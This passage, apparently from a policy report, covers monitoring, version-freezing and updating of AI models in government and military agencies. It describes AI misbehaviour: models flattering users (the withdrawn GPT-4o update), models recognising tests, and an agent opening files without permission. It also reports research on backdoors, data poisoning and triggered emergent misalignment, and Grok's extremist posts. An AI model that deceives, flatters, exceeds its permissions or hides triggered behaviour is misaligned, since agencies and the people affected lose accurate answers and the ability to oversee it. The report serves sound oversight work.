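Human factors took up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the published papers, which suggests that researchers have neglected them. The comments don't show how common any of these problems is, since the organizers invited people with an interest in monitoring and worked from notes rather than recordings. The evidence was published in March 2026, but the workshops took place in April and May 2025 and the review stopped at papers released by June of that year, so it largely predates chatbots on the scale of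 GenAI.mil.

### Late and missing answers

All the sample sizes above assume that an expert can find out the right answer. Governments often can't, or can't in time. Suicide records reach Veterans Affairs about two years late, as the history of REACH VET showed, and a drone may photograph an object that nobody ever recovers.

The agency's own decisions can also hide whether the model was right. Suppose a model flags benefit claims for possible fraud, and investigators look only at flagged claims. They will learn how many flags were false alarms but not how many frauds the model missed, so a model that failed to recognize a new kind of fraud would appear to be doing well. Investigating a small random sample of unflagged claims would let the agency estimate how much fraud the model misses, although it means questioning people nobody suspects and spending money on claims that are mostly honest.

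### Disconnected devices and classified logs

A company with an online service can usually see its model's inputs and outputs within seconds. But a mine-hunting drone can't send anything until it surfaces, and a tank unit may send its data to the command post on a storage drive carried by the supply trucks. One workshop participant asked how to monitor a model at all in an air-gapped environment, which has no connection to outside networks.

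Some of the monitoring can happen on the device. An underwater drone could keep running statistics on image brightness, labels and confidence scores, transmit them when it surfaces, and send the images later. But the drones that return are not a random sample. A drone that fails to recognize a mine may be destroyed, and the data would then be missing the most important mistake.

Secrecy can also make a model's failures harder to diagnose. In May 2026, the Department of Defense announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, to put advanced AI on its classified networks (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). The questions staff ask on these networks, and the model's answers, will often be classified. An engineer who built the model can't read the log of a failure without a clearance, and a cleared analyst may not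 know how the model works. The department could clear some of the vendor's engineers, or have its own staff write an unclassified example that produces the same mistake.

Civil agencies face a milder version of this problem with personal data. A benefits chatbot's logs contain names, incomes and illnesses, and the law may forbid an agency from sharing them without consent. Removing the names may not be enough, because times and details of activity can still identify a person.

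### What the vendor can see

The vendor of a hosted model knows when it changed the weights, hidden instructions or safety filters. It can see problems across thousands of customers, while an agency sees only its own requests and answers. But the vendor may not know what the agency did with an answer or whether it turned out to be right. Rao and colleagues cite research on what each party doesn't know, including a finding that developers often don't know how people use their models unless a customer tells them.

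In one experiment, teams of investigators tried to discover a hidden objective in a model. Their success depended heavily on being able to examine samples of the training data, and the team without that access failed. A customer of a hosted model usually lacks that access too.

An agency can still detect some changes from outside. It can save a few hundred typical requests, send them to the model every day and compare the answers. If many answers change overnight, the vendor has probably changed something, and the agency can ask what. The method won't reveal the cause, and it covers only the kinds of request the agency saved. It also misses any use outside the approved system, such as staff pasting work into a chatbot on their personal accounts.

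### Monitoring a language model

Before an agency can measure drift in a language model's written answers, it has to define what counts as a good one. An expert can mark a label from a mine-detection model right or wrong, but a language model's two-page summary of a regulation might be accurate except for one missing exception.

Human experts can grade the answers against a checklist, but they are slow and expensive, so many developers use a second language model as the judge. This saves labor, but the judge's errors make changes in quality harder to detect. Suppose the judge wrongly passes 20 percent of bad answers and wrongly fails 5 percent of good ones. If the true share of good answers falls from 90 to 85 percent, the measured share will fall from 87.5 to about 83.8 percent. To detect this smaller change with the same reliability as before, the agency would need about 520 graded answers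 instead of 253. The judge's vendor may also update it, which could change the scores even if the model under test has not changed. Experts should therefore regrade a sample of the judge's decisions from time to time.

A language model's answers also vary from one run to the next. If a model answers a question correctly nine times out of ten, two runs on the same day will disagree about 18 percent of the time. One changed answer is no evidence of drift, so staff have to repeat each request several times to see whether the pattern of answers has shifted.

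Inputs are also harder to compare for a chatbot than for a detector. Requests arrive as free text about any subject, so analysts have to group them by topic before they can tell whether, for example, questions about travel claims have doubled. Anthropic's Clio, which finds patterns in how people use the company's chatbot, does something similar. Its developers acknowledged that it can't be certain what a user intended, and that protecting privacy means giving up detail. A shift in topics matters more for a chatbot because users can give it a new job without telling anyone. If an agency tested a tool on summaries, users might be drafting legal advice with it six months later.

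Users also change. They may learn to phrase requests better, which makes a declining model look steady, or start accepting answers they would once have checked. Workshop participants also worried about models that flatter users by agreeing with them. Such a model could appear to have improved in a satisfaction survey.

An agency has to monitor an AI agent's actions as well as its final answer. An agent may finish a task correctly after opening a file it had no permission to read, and only a log of its steps would show that. Testing agents is difficult because long tasks are expensive to repeat and some advanced models can recognize when they are being tested.

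### What the Banks–Gillibrand bill would make vendors report

A bill before the US Senate would require large AI contractors to give the Department of Defense some of the information that only they hold. Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, introduced the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act in October 2026. According to Vincent, the secretary of defense would have 180 days after it became law to issue the reporting rules. The rules would apply to companies that have AI deals with the department worth $100 million or more, subject to some further conditions.

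These companies would have to report their security practices, who has access to a model's weights and training, and any suspected incident that materially affected the technology's security, integrity or availability. They would also have to disclose theft or sabotage of models and data, and past cases of a model evading its safeguards or acting without a prompt.

| Deadline | What the contractor would have to do |
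|---|---|
| At least every 90 days | Certify that the information it has submitted is still accurate and complete |
| Within 72 hours of discovery | Report national security incidents, such as theft of model weights |
| Within seven days of finding that an issue is material | Report material vulnerabilities in a model, or worrying behavior by it |

The bill is mainly about spies and security, and it would do less about ordinary drift. A slow decline in the quality of a chatbot's summaries does not obviously count as a vulnerability or worrying behavior. The seven-day period starts only when the company concludes that the issue is material, which gives the company some control over the timing. The Navy's mine-detection contract with Domino Data Lab, worth up to $99.7 million, would on its own fall just short of the bill's $100 million threshold.

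A House proposal comes closer to addressing drift. According to *New AI Incident Reporting Framework Proposed for DOD*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, it would create a program for defense staff and contractors to report AI incidents, including cases where a system's performance materially degrades. A draft of the annual defense bill from the House Armed Services Committee lists a program of that name. Another House proposal, Representative Jackson of Texas's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), would give AI contractors only voluntary guidance on insider threats.

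In early December 2026, the Banks–Gillibrand bill was still a proposal. Senator Gillibrand's office had announced the same 72-hour and seven-day deadlines in June as part of an earlier plan. The annual defense bill may offer a faster route than a separate vote, and Banks has worked on such reporting rules for that bill, according to Fox's *Sen. Jim Banks warns of Chinese insider threats in US AI labs*. If Congress doesn't pass the rules before its session ends in January 2027, the senators will have to introduce them again.

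## Is it safer to freeze a model version?

An agency that monitors a model still has to decide how often to change it. It can freeze a version by keeping the weights and settings fixed, usually because that version passed the agency's tests, or it can install new versions as the developer releases them. Both choices carry risks, because a frozen model stays the same while its surroundings change, and a new version may break something that worked.

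### What an agency gains by freezing

While a model is frozen, its test results describe the version that people are using. If testers find that it misreads handwritten forms, the agency can tell caseworkers to check those forms themselves. After an update, nobody knows whether that advice still holds until someone tests the new version.

Freezing also gives an agency time to measure a model properly. In the earlier example, an agency needed 253 labeled cases to notice a fall in accuracy from 90 to 85 percent. If its experts check 30 cases a week, that takes more than eight weeks. Vendors now release new models about that often. The dates in Anthropic's *Model deprecations* imply that the company launched five versions of Claude Opus between February and September 2026, an average of 57 days apart. The version dates Microsoft lists for GPT-5.1, 5.2, 5.4 and 5.5 average 54 days apart. An agency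 that adopted every version would finish measuring each one at about the time the next arrived.

A frozen model also lets an investigator rerun a disputed case. A detector will normally give the same label and score for the same image. A language model's answers vary, but an investigator can send the same request many times and see how often the disputed answer appears.

To reproduce an earlier answer, an agency has to keep the model's weights and the instructions, reference documents, software and settings it used at the time. The temperature setting controls how much chance affects the choice of each word, and a low temperature makes answers more repeatable. Anthropic removed temperature and two related settings from the October 2026 version of its programming interface, and it advises customers to guide the model with instructions instead. A customer can therefore stay on the same model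 version and still lose a way to make its answers more repeatable.

### Why aviation starts with frozen models

Aviation regulators have so far concentrated on models that do not learn in service. The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap for AI safety separates "learned" AI, which stays fixed in use, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 guidance covers models that developers train beforehand and freeze at approval. In November 2025 the agency began turning that guidance into formal specifications. The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE have been writing an industry standard, ARP6983/ED-324, which also starts with models trained before they enter service.

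Under this approach, a manufacturer can still improve a model by collecting data from flights, retraining it on the ground and submitting the result as a new version. But the model can't change between approvals, so the evidence the regulator relied on always applies to the weights on board.

The European guidance also calls for developers to define the conditions in which a model will operate, such as the weather, the altitude and the type of runway. A frozen model becomes less safe as real conditions depart from the defined ones. Aviation is an easier setting for a frozen model than mine warfare because runways change slowly and are not designed to deceive a camera. Regulators have approved very little machine learning for safety-critical functions in aircraft, so their preference for frozen models reflects caution more than a long safety record.

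### What a frozen model loses

A frozen model cannot adapt to drift, and its known weaknesses remain. The Marines' cardboard-box trick would keep working until someone retrained the detector, and REACH VET continued to omit sexual trauma for 15 months after a charity's warning. A frozen language model's knowledge of the law also goes out of date.

Even when a model's weights are frozen, the software around them still needs security patches. Microsoft says that in its government cloud, the weights of a generally available model are fixed and security patches to the software that runs it do not affect the outputs. An agency can check this by sending the same set of saved requests before and after each patch and comparing the outputs.

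### How long vendors keep a model available

An agency that holds a copy of a model's weights can keep using that version for as long as it has hardware to run it, but a hosted model is available only until the vendor retires it. Anthropic has deprecated most of its models about a year after release, and it promises at least 60 days' notice before retirement. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models unless safety or compliance requires a faster schedule. Yet on October 14, 2026, it announced that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 would shut down three months later, on January 14.

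The table compares retirement dates on the vendors' own services with those on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. The Azure dates come from schedules Microsoft had posted by May and June 2026.

| Model | Service | Version date | Retirement | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Anthropic | August 5, 2025 | August 5, 2026 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic | September 29, 2025 | November 30, 2026 | 14 |
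| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 7, 2025 | December 11, 2026 | 16 |
| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI | April 14, 2025 | January 14, 2027 | 21 |
| GPT-4.1 | Azure, commercial | April 14, 2025 | October 14, 2026 | 18 |
| GPT-4.1 | Azure Government | April 14, 2025 | October 14, 2027 | 30 |
| GPT-5.1 | Azure, commercial and Government | November 13, 2025 | May 15, 2027 | 18 |
| GPT-5.5 | Azure, commercial | April 24, 2026 | April 23, 2027 | 12 |

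Government customers got an extra year of GPT-4.1, but GPT-5.1 is due to retire from the commercial and government clouds on the same day. This follows Microsoft's general policy of retiring Azure Government models 18 months after their commercial launch. The 18 months start before government customers can use the model. In May 2026, the newest OpenAI language model on Microsoft's government list was the six-month-old GPT-5.1, while commercial customers already had GPT-5.5. Microsoft has since added GPT-5.6 to the government cloud.

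If $L$ is the time from commercial launch to retirement, $d$ the delay before the model reaches the government cloud and $t$ the time the agency spends testing it, the time left for actual use is

$$L_{use} = L - d - t$$

If a model has an 18-month life, a six-month delay and two months of testing leave an agency ten months of use. Over the five years of a common form of federal service contract (a base year and four one-year options), the agency would need to replace the model five times. Over the 20 years for which Cruickshank and Kohtz planned the upkeep of an Army detector, it would need 23 replacements. Even with no delay or testing, it would need three replacements during the contract and 13 over the 20 years.

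### Thirty days to test a replacement

Microsoft says its government clouds typically support one version of a model at a time, with a 30-day overlap when a new one arrives. Customers can try the replacement in the commercial cloud about 90 days before the old model retires. But agencies often aren't allowed to send real case files there, so they would have to test with invented or sanitized examples first.

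For a single use, 30 days may be enough. But if an agency uses the same model for 20 jobs and wants to check 253 cases for each, at 15 minutes a case, it will need 1,265 hours of expert time, or seven to eight people working full time for the month.

An agency that misses the deadline may be switched to a different model anyway. When one version of GPT-4o retired on March 31, 2026, Microsoft automatically moved customers on its standard plans to GPT-4.1 if a matching service was available. Customers who pay for reserved capacity are not moved, and their requests fail if they do nothing. Staff notice such an outage at once, but an automatic upgrade keeps the service running, so an office could go on deciding claims with a model it has never tested.

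On OpenAI's own service, a fine-tuned model shuts down together with the model it came from. After January 6, 2027, even existing customers will be unable to start new fine-tuning jobs on the self-service platform, so an agency could not repeat its fine-tuning on the successor there. Microsoft plans to run fine-tuned versions of GPT-4.1 in its commercial cloud until October 2027, a year longer than the standard model.

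Agencies have some ways to keep a hosted version longer. OpenAI may sell dedicated capacity for a model after its shutdown date. Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of retired models and hopes to make those models available again someday, but it acknowledges that researchers currently lose access to models they need for comparisons. An agency can also choose a model whose weights are public, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, and keep its own copy, but it then has to run and secure the model itself.

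### The Pentagon's case for moving fast

The US Department of Defense adopted the opposite policy in its AI strategy memo of January 9, 2026 (Department of War, 2026). The secretary ordered the chief AI office to work with vendors so that the department can deploy the latest models within 30 days of public release. This will be "a primary procurement criterion" for models. The secretary also wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment."

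The memo does not define "alignment." The word probably means how well AI systems do what people intend, but it could mean agreement among the department's offices, because the passage is about learning speed and deployment.

The secretary mainly argues that military AI is a race. Commercial models improve so quickly that a force using models months or years old gives up an advantage, and an enemy can adapt while officials complete paperwork designed for older technology. The memo's remedy is to give operators AI, gather feedback within days and update the AI faster than the enemy can respond.

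The history of older systems gives this argument some support. The corrected Patriot software reached Dhahran a day too late, and F-35 squadrons have waited years for an update. A department that can install a new model in 30 days can also repair a dangerous one in that time, but it may lose this ability if it seldom makes changes.

### Objections to the 30-day target

The memo applies one judgment about risk to very different uses. Its projects include GenAI.mil, where staff draft documents, and a network of AI agents to support battle management "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" (the kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it). An officer loses a few minutes to a slightly worse draft, but a worse target recommendation could kill people. The secretary gave no estimate of either kind of risk, so the claim that delay is more dangerous may be right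 for some uses and wrong for others.

The target also favors models with the shortest track records. When the department deploys a model, other customers will have used it for at most a month, and some weaknesses take longer to appear. A vendor might meet the procurement criterion by preparing its government version earlier, which would be useful. It might also test less, because the criterion rewards delivery within 30 days regardless of how the new version performs.

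The memo lists testing, certification and authorizations to operate among the areas in which officials must remove "blockers". It creates a monthly board that can waive any requirement not set by statute. Some of those requirements may well be pointless, but others may be the only reason anyone compares a new version with the old one. The secretary ordered measures of deployment speed, usage, mission impact and a model's objectivity, but the memo does not call for measuring how often an update makes a model worse at an existing task.

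The Pentagon's AI chief has since defended the pace, saying that "unilateral disarmament" is the wrong response to calls for a slowdown in AI development (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). That argument is weaker against freezing a version for a particular job, because the department could buy and test every new model immediately while a targeting system stayed on the last version that passed its tests.

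### What happened on GenAI.mil

The department's chatbot platform shows how far practice has been from the target.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 9, 2025 | GenAI.mil opens with Google's Gemini |
| January 9, 2026 | The memo sets the 30-day target |
| February 9 | OpenAI announces that ChatGPT will join the platform |
| April | Gemini 3.1 Pro arrives eight weeks after its commercial release |
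| June 16 | Reports say OpenAI expects ChatGPT to be ready in early July |
| August 31 | ChatGPT and Grok go live |

The best test of the 30-day target is Gemini 3.1 Pro, because Google was already on the platform and only had to deliver a new version. According to Nextgov's *Pentagon adds Google’s latest model to GenAI.mil as usage soars* (2026), the head of Google's public-sector business said that defense users were getting the model "only eight weeks behind" commercial customers. That is nearly twice the target. Google, which sells government customers a secured part of its commercial cloud, said its competitors could not have done it as fast. Some defense users had already been trying a preview of the model for several weeks.

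ChatGPT took much longer, arriving almost seven months after OpenAI's announcement. *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in 'early July', OpenAI says* (Konkel and Kelley, 2026) reported the company's forecast in June, but the product arrived about eight weeks after the forecast date. This was the first delivery from a new vendor, so it is a poor guide to how long an update will take. The Department of War's launch announcement also didn't name the model version, so the model's age can't be calculated.

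Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026) describes the work behind the delay. The department had to find computing power, track users' security conditions, gather the data the model would use and anticipate what people would ask. The Defense Information Systems Agency builds the separate environment, and the National Security Agency looks for ways an attacker could get in or the model could get out. A former defense official called the process "arduous".

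So the memo didn't abolish security testing, at least in this case. But the tests the official described are about protecting data and networks, and they would not show whether a new version summarizes a regulation less accurately than the old one.

No comparable figure seems to be public for any version that reached the platform after April. Now that OpenAI and Starshield AI have their environments in place, their next updates will show whether 30 days is achievable. Faster delivery may not help users much by itself. A DefenseScoop commentary was positive about the platform's efforts to keep pace with commercial products but described the platform as clunky to fit into daily work.

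Each update also affects more people and more tools. Nextgov reported that users had built over 100,000 AI agents on GenAI.mil by April. Many are probably experiments that nobody uses, but if their owners spent five minutes checking each one after a model change, the work would take more than 8,000 hours. With a new version every eight weeks, they would have to do it six times a year.

### When to freeze

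The best interval between updates depends on how fast a model declines and how much an update costs. Suppose that each update costs $K$ hours of testing and repairs, and that correcting the model's mistakes takes $g$ more hours per month for every month since the last update. If each update restores the original performance, the total work is lowest with an interval of

$$T = \sqrt{\frac{2K}{g}}$$

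If an update takes 200 hours of work and $g$ is 4, the agency should update every ten months. If an enemy is adapting and $g$ is 100, it should update every two months. Halving the hours an update takes would shorten the best interval by about 30 percent, so an agency that wants to update more often has a reason to invest in better tests. The formula assumes a steady decline and treats all mistakes as hours of work, so it is unsuitable for deciding how to handle a rare but deadly failure.

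The table applies the same reasoning to different uses.

| Use | Better policy | When to change the model |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft control or weapon targeting | Freeze between approvals | After a serious fault, or before a new mission, region or type of target |
| Benefit decisions and prison risk scores | Freeze between scheduled reviews | When the law changes or a review finds a decline |
| Mine detection | Freeze during each mission | Before moving to new waters, or when a new kind of mine appears |
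| Drafting and searching by office staff | Update soon after release | When the new version passes a short set of typical tasks |
| Defense against cyberattacks | Update quickly, with a way to go back | When attackers change their methods |

Freezing a model version is the better choice when a mistake could do serious harm, when people have a right to challenge a decision, or when nobody checks each answer before acting on it. Fast updates suit work that a competent person reviews anyway. The better choice for a chatbot can change with its use, even if its software stays the same. For example, staff might begin using a drafting tool to decide claims.

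An agency that freezes a model should set an expiry date when it approves the version, well before the vendor's retirement date, and start testing a successor early enough to have a choice. Until then, it needs to check the model regularly against a labeled sample and give it current rules. It also needs a faster procedure for urgent repairs, because a dangerous fault must be fixed before the next yearly review. For a hosted model, the agency should find out whether the vendor upgrades customers automatically and, where it can, choose a plan that doesn't.

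The 30-day target is compatible with much of this if the department treats it as a deadline for making a new model available to test. Offices that draft memos could switch immediately, and those with more dangerous work could stay on the old version until the new one had passed their own tests. Vendors would then have to keep both versions running for longer than the 30 days that Microsoft's government clouds typically allow.

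## What can go wrong when a model is retrained or updated?

An update can make a model better on average and still introduce new mistakes. Suppose an agency tests two versions of a benefits model on the same 100 cases. The old version gets 90 right and the new one gets 92, but the new one gets 4 cases wrong that the old one got right.

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
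| Old version right | 86 | 4 | 90 |
| Old version wrong | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Total | 92 | 8 | 100 |

The new version fixes 6 of the old version's 10 mistakes but makes 4 new ones, so the score rises from 90 to 92 out of 100. The two scores alone don't show how many mistakes are new. They would be the same if the new version had made no new mistakes, or if all 8 of its mistakes were new.

Researchers call a case that the old version got right and the new version gets wrong a negative flip. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) divides the number of negative flips by the total number of cases, which gives 4 percent here. Other researchers divide by the number of cases the old version got right, which gives 4.4 percent.

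The test is also weak evidence that the new version is better at all. The two versions performed differently on only 10 cases, with the new version doing better on 6 and the old version on 4. If the versions were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about three-quarters of the time.

Updates are especially risky when staff have learned where the old version makes mistakes. Suppose all 10 of its mistakes were on handwritten forms, and caseworkers had learned to check every handwritten form, so they caught all 10 and the office made no errors. The new version makes 4 mistakes on handwritten forms and 4 on typed forms, which nobody checks. The model's accuracy has risen from 90 to 92 percent, but the office's has fallen from 100 to 96 percent. *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) found in experiments that a more accurate AI adviser could similarly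 make the team perform worse if it began to fail where people had learned to trust it.

### Regressions in recent language models

Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, measured whether performance on individual questions got worse across three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5 models. They asked each version 900 questions, 50 times each. They counted a question as reliably worse if its success rate fell by at least 20 percentage points and the drop was unlikely to be due to chance.

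| Update | Test | Change in average score (points) | Questions reliably better | Questions reliably worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | Graduate-level knowledge | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | Olympiad mathematics | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | Following instructions | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | Graduate-level knowledge | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | Olympiad mathematics | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
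| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | Following instructions | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |

The 3.9-point fall in the last row matters less to people who read the answers themselves, because it shrank to 0.04 points when Xu and Wu used a scoring method that tolerated small differences in format. But a program that expects an answer in an exact format would still fail. Skipping a version didn't avoid the problem either, since performance on 13.3 percent of the instruction questions got reliably worse between GPT-5.4 and 5.6 Sol.

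These percentages probably overstate the regressions in routine office work. Xu and Wu chose tests that were neither too easy nor too hard for the models, because a question that every version always answers correctly can't reveal a change.

Small upgrades may be especially hard to justify. In *MUSCLE*, Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024) found more negative flips, cases the old model got right and the new one gets wrong, when the new model was only slightly better than the old one. They also trained an add-on for the new model that reduced these flips by up to about 40 percent.

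An agency can easily miss such changes if it asks each question only once. *Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) compared two versions of Meta's Llama 3 on 2,000 questions, asking each question ten times. A single run missed about two in five of the real changes, and about a quarter of the changes it flagged were noise. These shares are approximate because the paper's counts of changed questions don't all agree. The newer version was better overall but worse at physics.

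There is also no reliable way to predict which answers an update will break. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, tested several warning signs on small open models, including the new model's confidence and how far its outputs had moved from the old model's. On multiple-choice questions that the old model had answered correctly, the new model's low confidence was a good warning sign, with an AUC of 0.82 to 0.85 on the main test. But an agency rarely knows in advance which old answers were right. When Sheng and Lu included all the questions, the AUC fell to between 0.59 and 0.63, not much better than chance.

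They also tried sending the riskiest 10 percent of questions back to the old model. Only one of the three examples they describe in detail showed a clear net gain, of 1.8 points, because the old model got some questions wrong that the new one would have answered correctly. This would be even harder for an agency with a hosted model, because many of the warning signs require access to the model's internal numbers.

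### When the software around the model fails

A new model can also break the program that calls it. *When the Model Retires* (2026) examined what happened to open-source applications when vendors withdrew the models they used. Some stopped working, and others failed because the new model rejected an old setting, such as temperature.

In 14 of 180 confirmed migrations, the application failed silently because its error-handling code turned the vendor's "model not found" message into an apology, an empty result or a made-up answer. One application for identifying dog breeds answered "Golden Retriever" every time. A benefits program with the same fault could return "not eligible" every time, and a check that the service was running would not detect the fault.

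Breakage was more common where vendors gave less notice. Among migrations made after a shutdown, breakage affected 63 percent of those from Anthropic's models, 29 percent of those from Google's and 19 percent of those from OpenAI's. These rates may not apply to agencies, because small open-source projects may be less careful than a government contractor.

A chatbot may call a model several times to answer one request. *AI Assurance* (2026), a guide to testing business systems, gives the example of a chatbot that runs a safety check, classifies the question, rewrites it, drafts the answer and formats it in separate steps. It recommends retesting each step when the model changes. If each of the five steps still worked 98 percent of the time after an update, and their failures were independent, the whole chain would work about 90 percent of the time.

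### Forgetting

Retraining can erase old skills because a neural network uses the same weights for everything it has learned, and nothing protects a skill that the new examples don't require. The psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described this in 1989, after a network that had learned to add one to a number lost the skill while learning to add two. Researchers call this loss catastrophic forgetting.

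Suppose a mine detector on Navy drones finds 95 percent of Russian mines in the Baltic, and the Navy retrains it only on images from the Strait of Hormuz. It might then find 93 percent of Iranian mines but only 70 percent of Russian ones. The detector would pass tests in the strait, and the Navy would discover the loss when the drones went back to the Baltic.

The simplest remedy is to retrain on the old and new data together, which Afdideh and colleagues describe as a way to reduce forgetting. The agency has to keep the old data and pay for longer training runs. It can also limit how much retraining changes the weights, or leave them unchanged and train a separate add-on for each region. If it has kept the old weights, it could reload the Baltic version.

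### Bad labels and poisoned data

The quality of a retrained model depends on the accuracy of its new labels. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets*, estimated that on average at least 3.3 percent of the labels in ten widely used test sets were wrong. That is more than the two-point improvement in the benefits example, so an agency could choose the worse model because of errors in its own test labels. Labels from a busy command post may well be less accurate. If soldiers see the model's guess before they label and usually accept it, the model's mistakes enter the new training data marked as correct.

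An enemy can also poison the training data. In *BadNets* (2017), Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg trained a road-sign classifier that worked normally except that it read a stop sign with a particular sticker as a speed limit sign. The flaw partly survived when they retrained the network for another task, and accuracy on that task dropped by 25 percent on average when the sticker was present. A regression test that used only images without the sticker would have missed the flaw.

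Poisoning can work even when every label is correct. In the earlier example of the crab pots, an enemy who knew that the navy retrained on its drones' images could first scatter harmless pots for analysts to correctly label as harmless, then add the explosives later.

Poisoned training data can also compromise language models. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a hidden trigger in models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, even though the largest had trained on far more clean text than the smallest. The trigger only made the models produce gibberish, a behavior much easier to plant than a subtle change in judgment.

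### When narrow training changes everything else

Fine-tuning can also change behavior that seems unrelated to the training examples. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) named this emergent misalignment in a paper of that title. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for help with code and the assistant supplied code with a security hole, without mentioning it. They then asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to programming.

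On eight selected questions, the fine-tuned model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 percent of the time, such as suggesting that AI should enslave humans or giving dangerous advice to a bored user. The original GPT-4o never gave such answers to these questions. On a broader set of questions, the fine-tuned model gave them about 6 percent of the time.

Betley and colleagues also trained comparison models. One was trained on secure code and showed no such change. Another was trained on the same insecure code, but the users in its examples had requested insecure code for a security class, and that model didn't become hostile either. The effect therefore depended on both the code and what the examples implied about the assistant's intentions. Another version misbehaved only when a request contained a trigger phrase, so ordinary tests would have missed the misbehavior.

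Other researchers soon reproduced the effect with different data. Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports tips. The models gave misaligned answers up to 40 percent of the time, and the effect appeared even in a model with half a billion weights. At OpenAI, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, traced much of the effect to an internal pattern associated with villainous characters. Training on a few hundred examples of good behavior was enough to restore the model.

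The experiments are limited evidence about fielded systems. The training data were deliberately harmful, most of the questions invited the model to reveal its attitudes, and another language model graded the answers. A model that makes hostile remarks in a test also may not act harmfully in use.

Ordinary fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) found that even harmless training examples made models somewhat more willing to help with dangerous requests.

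### Models tuned for military use

None of these experiments used military data, so they can't show whether a model tuned to plan strikes, deceive an enemy or break into computers would give worse advice about a soldier's medical leave. A military might want such a model to answer questions that a commercial chatbot refuses, and that change is legitimate under this report's definition of alignment. The danger is that the same training also changes other behavior.

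In *EdgeRunner 20B*, FitzGerald and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned an open OpenAI model on military material, and it did about as well as the original on most general tests. That is somewhat reassuring, but the tests mainly measured knowledge, reasoning and following instructions. A model could pass them and still give hostile answers to open-ended questions.

The comparison with the security class suggests stating the lawful purpose of each task in the training examples, a precaution that takes little effort. The agency should also test the model on subjects far from its new job. A mine detector doesn't need this test because it can output only labels and scores, but it can still forget what it learned earlier or learn from poisoned data.

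### OpenAI's withdrawn update

A flawed update from a vendor can affect every user at once. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT that flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI later wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model also validated doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. An intelligence analyst using such a model could get enthusiastic support for a mistaken theory.

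OpenAI combined several changes that each looked beneficial, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It concluded that the changes together had weakened the main signal that had limited flattery.

The update had passed its automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery and released the update. It changed the model's instructions late on April 27 and the next day began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours. The company has since said it will treat problems with a model's behavior as a reason to block a release, even if other measurements look good.

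### Grok's 16 hours

Late on July 7, 2025, xAI, which then ran the chatbot Grok, updated the software behind Grok's account on the social network X without retraining the model. The next day Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks until xAI stopped it from replying.

In an apology on July 12, xAI said the update had been active for 16 hours and was independent of the underlying language model. Old code had restored instructions that told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are "politically correct" and to match the tone of the post it was answering. As a result, Grok echoed extremist posts. xAI removed the code and published the new instructions.

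On July 14, two days after the apology, the Pentagon's chief AI office announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million. The failure occurred in the public version of Grok and doesn't show that a government version would have behaved the same way. But an agency that had tested Grok's weights and recorded its version number would have had no warning of this change, because both stayed the same.

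### Testing an update in stages

Apart from any formal approval, an agency can check an update in four stages, each exposing more people to it than the last.

Checking an update starts with fixed regression tests, which run the old and new versions on the same saved cases and list every case where the result changed. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends doing this after even a minor model update, and including a few cases that reveal the model's typical behavior. Passing some cases should be compulsory, so that a mine detector that misses a common type of mine fails regardless of its average score. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one example of a fault that affects 1 percent of cases, the agency needs about 300 cases. It should add every failure in the field to the test set, because the tests cover only what someone thought to include.

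Next, the agency runs both versions side by side on real work but acts only on the old version's answers. Experts can concentrate on the cases where the two disagree, because the rest can't affect which version is more accurate. At the rates in the benefits example, the versions would disagree on about 1,000 of 10,000 claims. A drone may lack the computing power to run two detectors, but the Navy can run the drone's recordings through the new one later. Comparing two versions of an AI agent requires a simulated setting, because they can't both send the same payment.

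Then one office starts using the new version. Suppose the office handles 300 cases a day and the update causes a serious new mistake in 1 case in 1,000. Over ten days, there is a 95 percent chance that the mistake will occur at least once, and it will occur about three times on average. If 20 offices of that size had switched together, there would have been about 60 mistakes. During this stage, the agency needs to measure whether the system's answers are correct as well as whether users like them, because OpenAI's trial users liked the version that flattered them.

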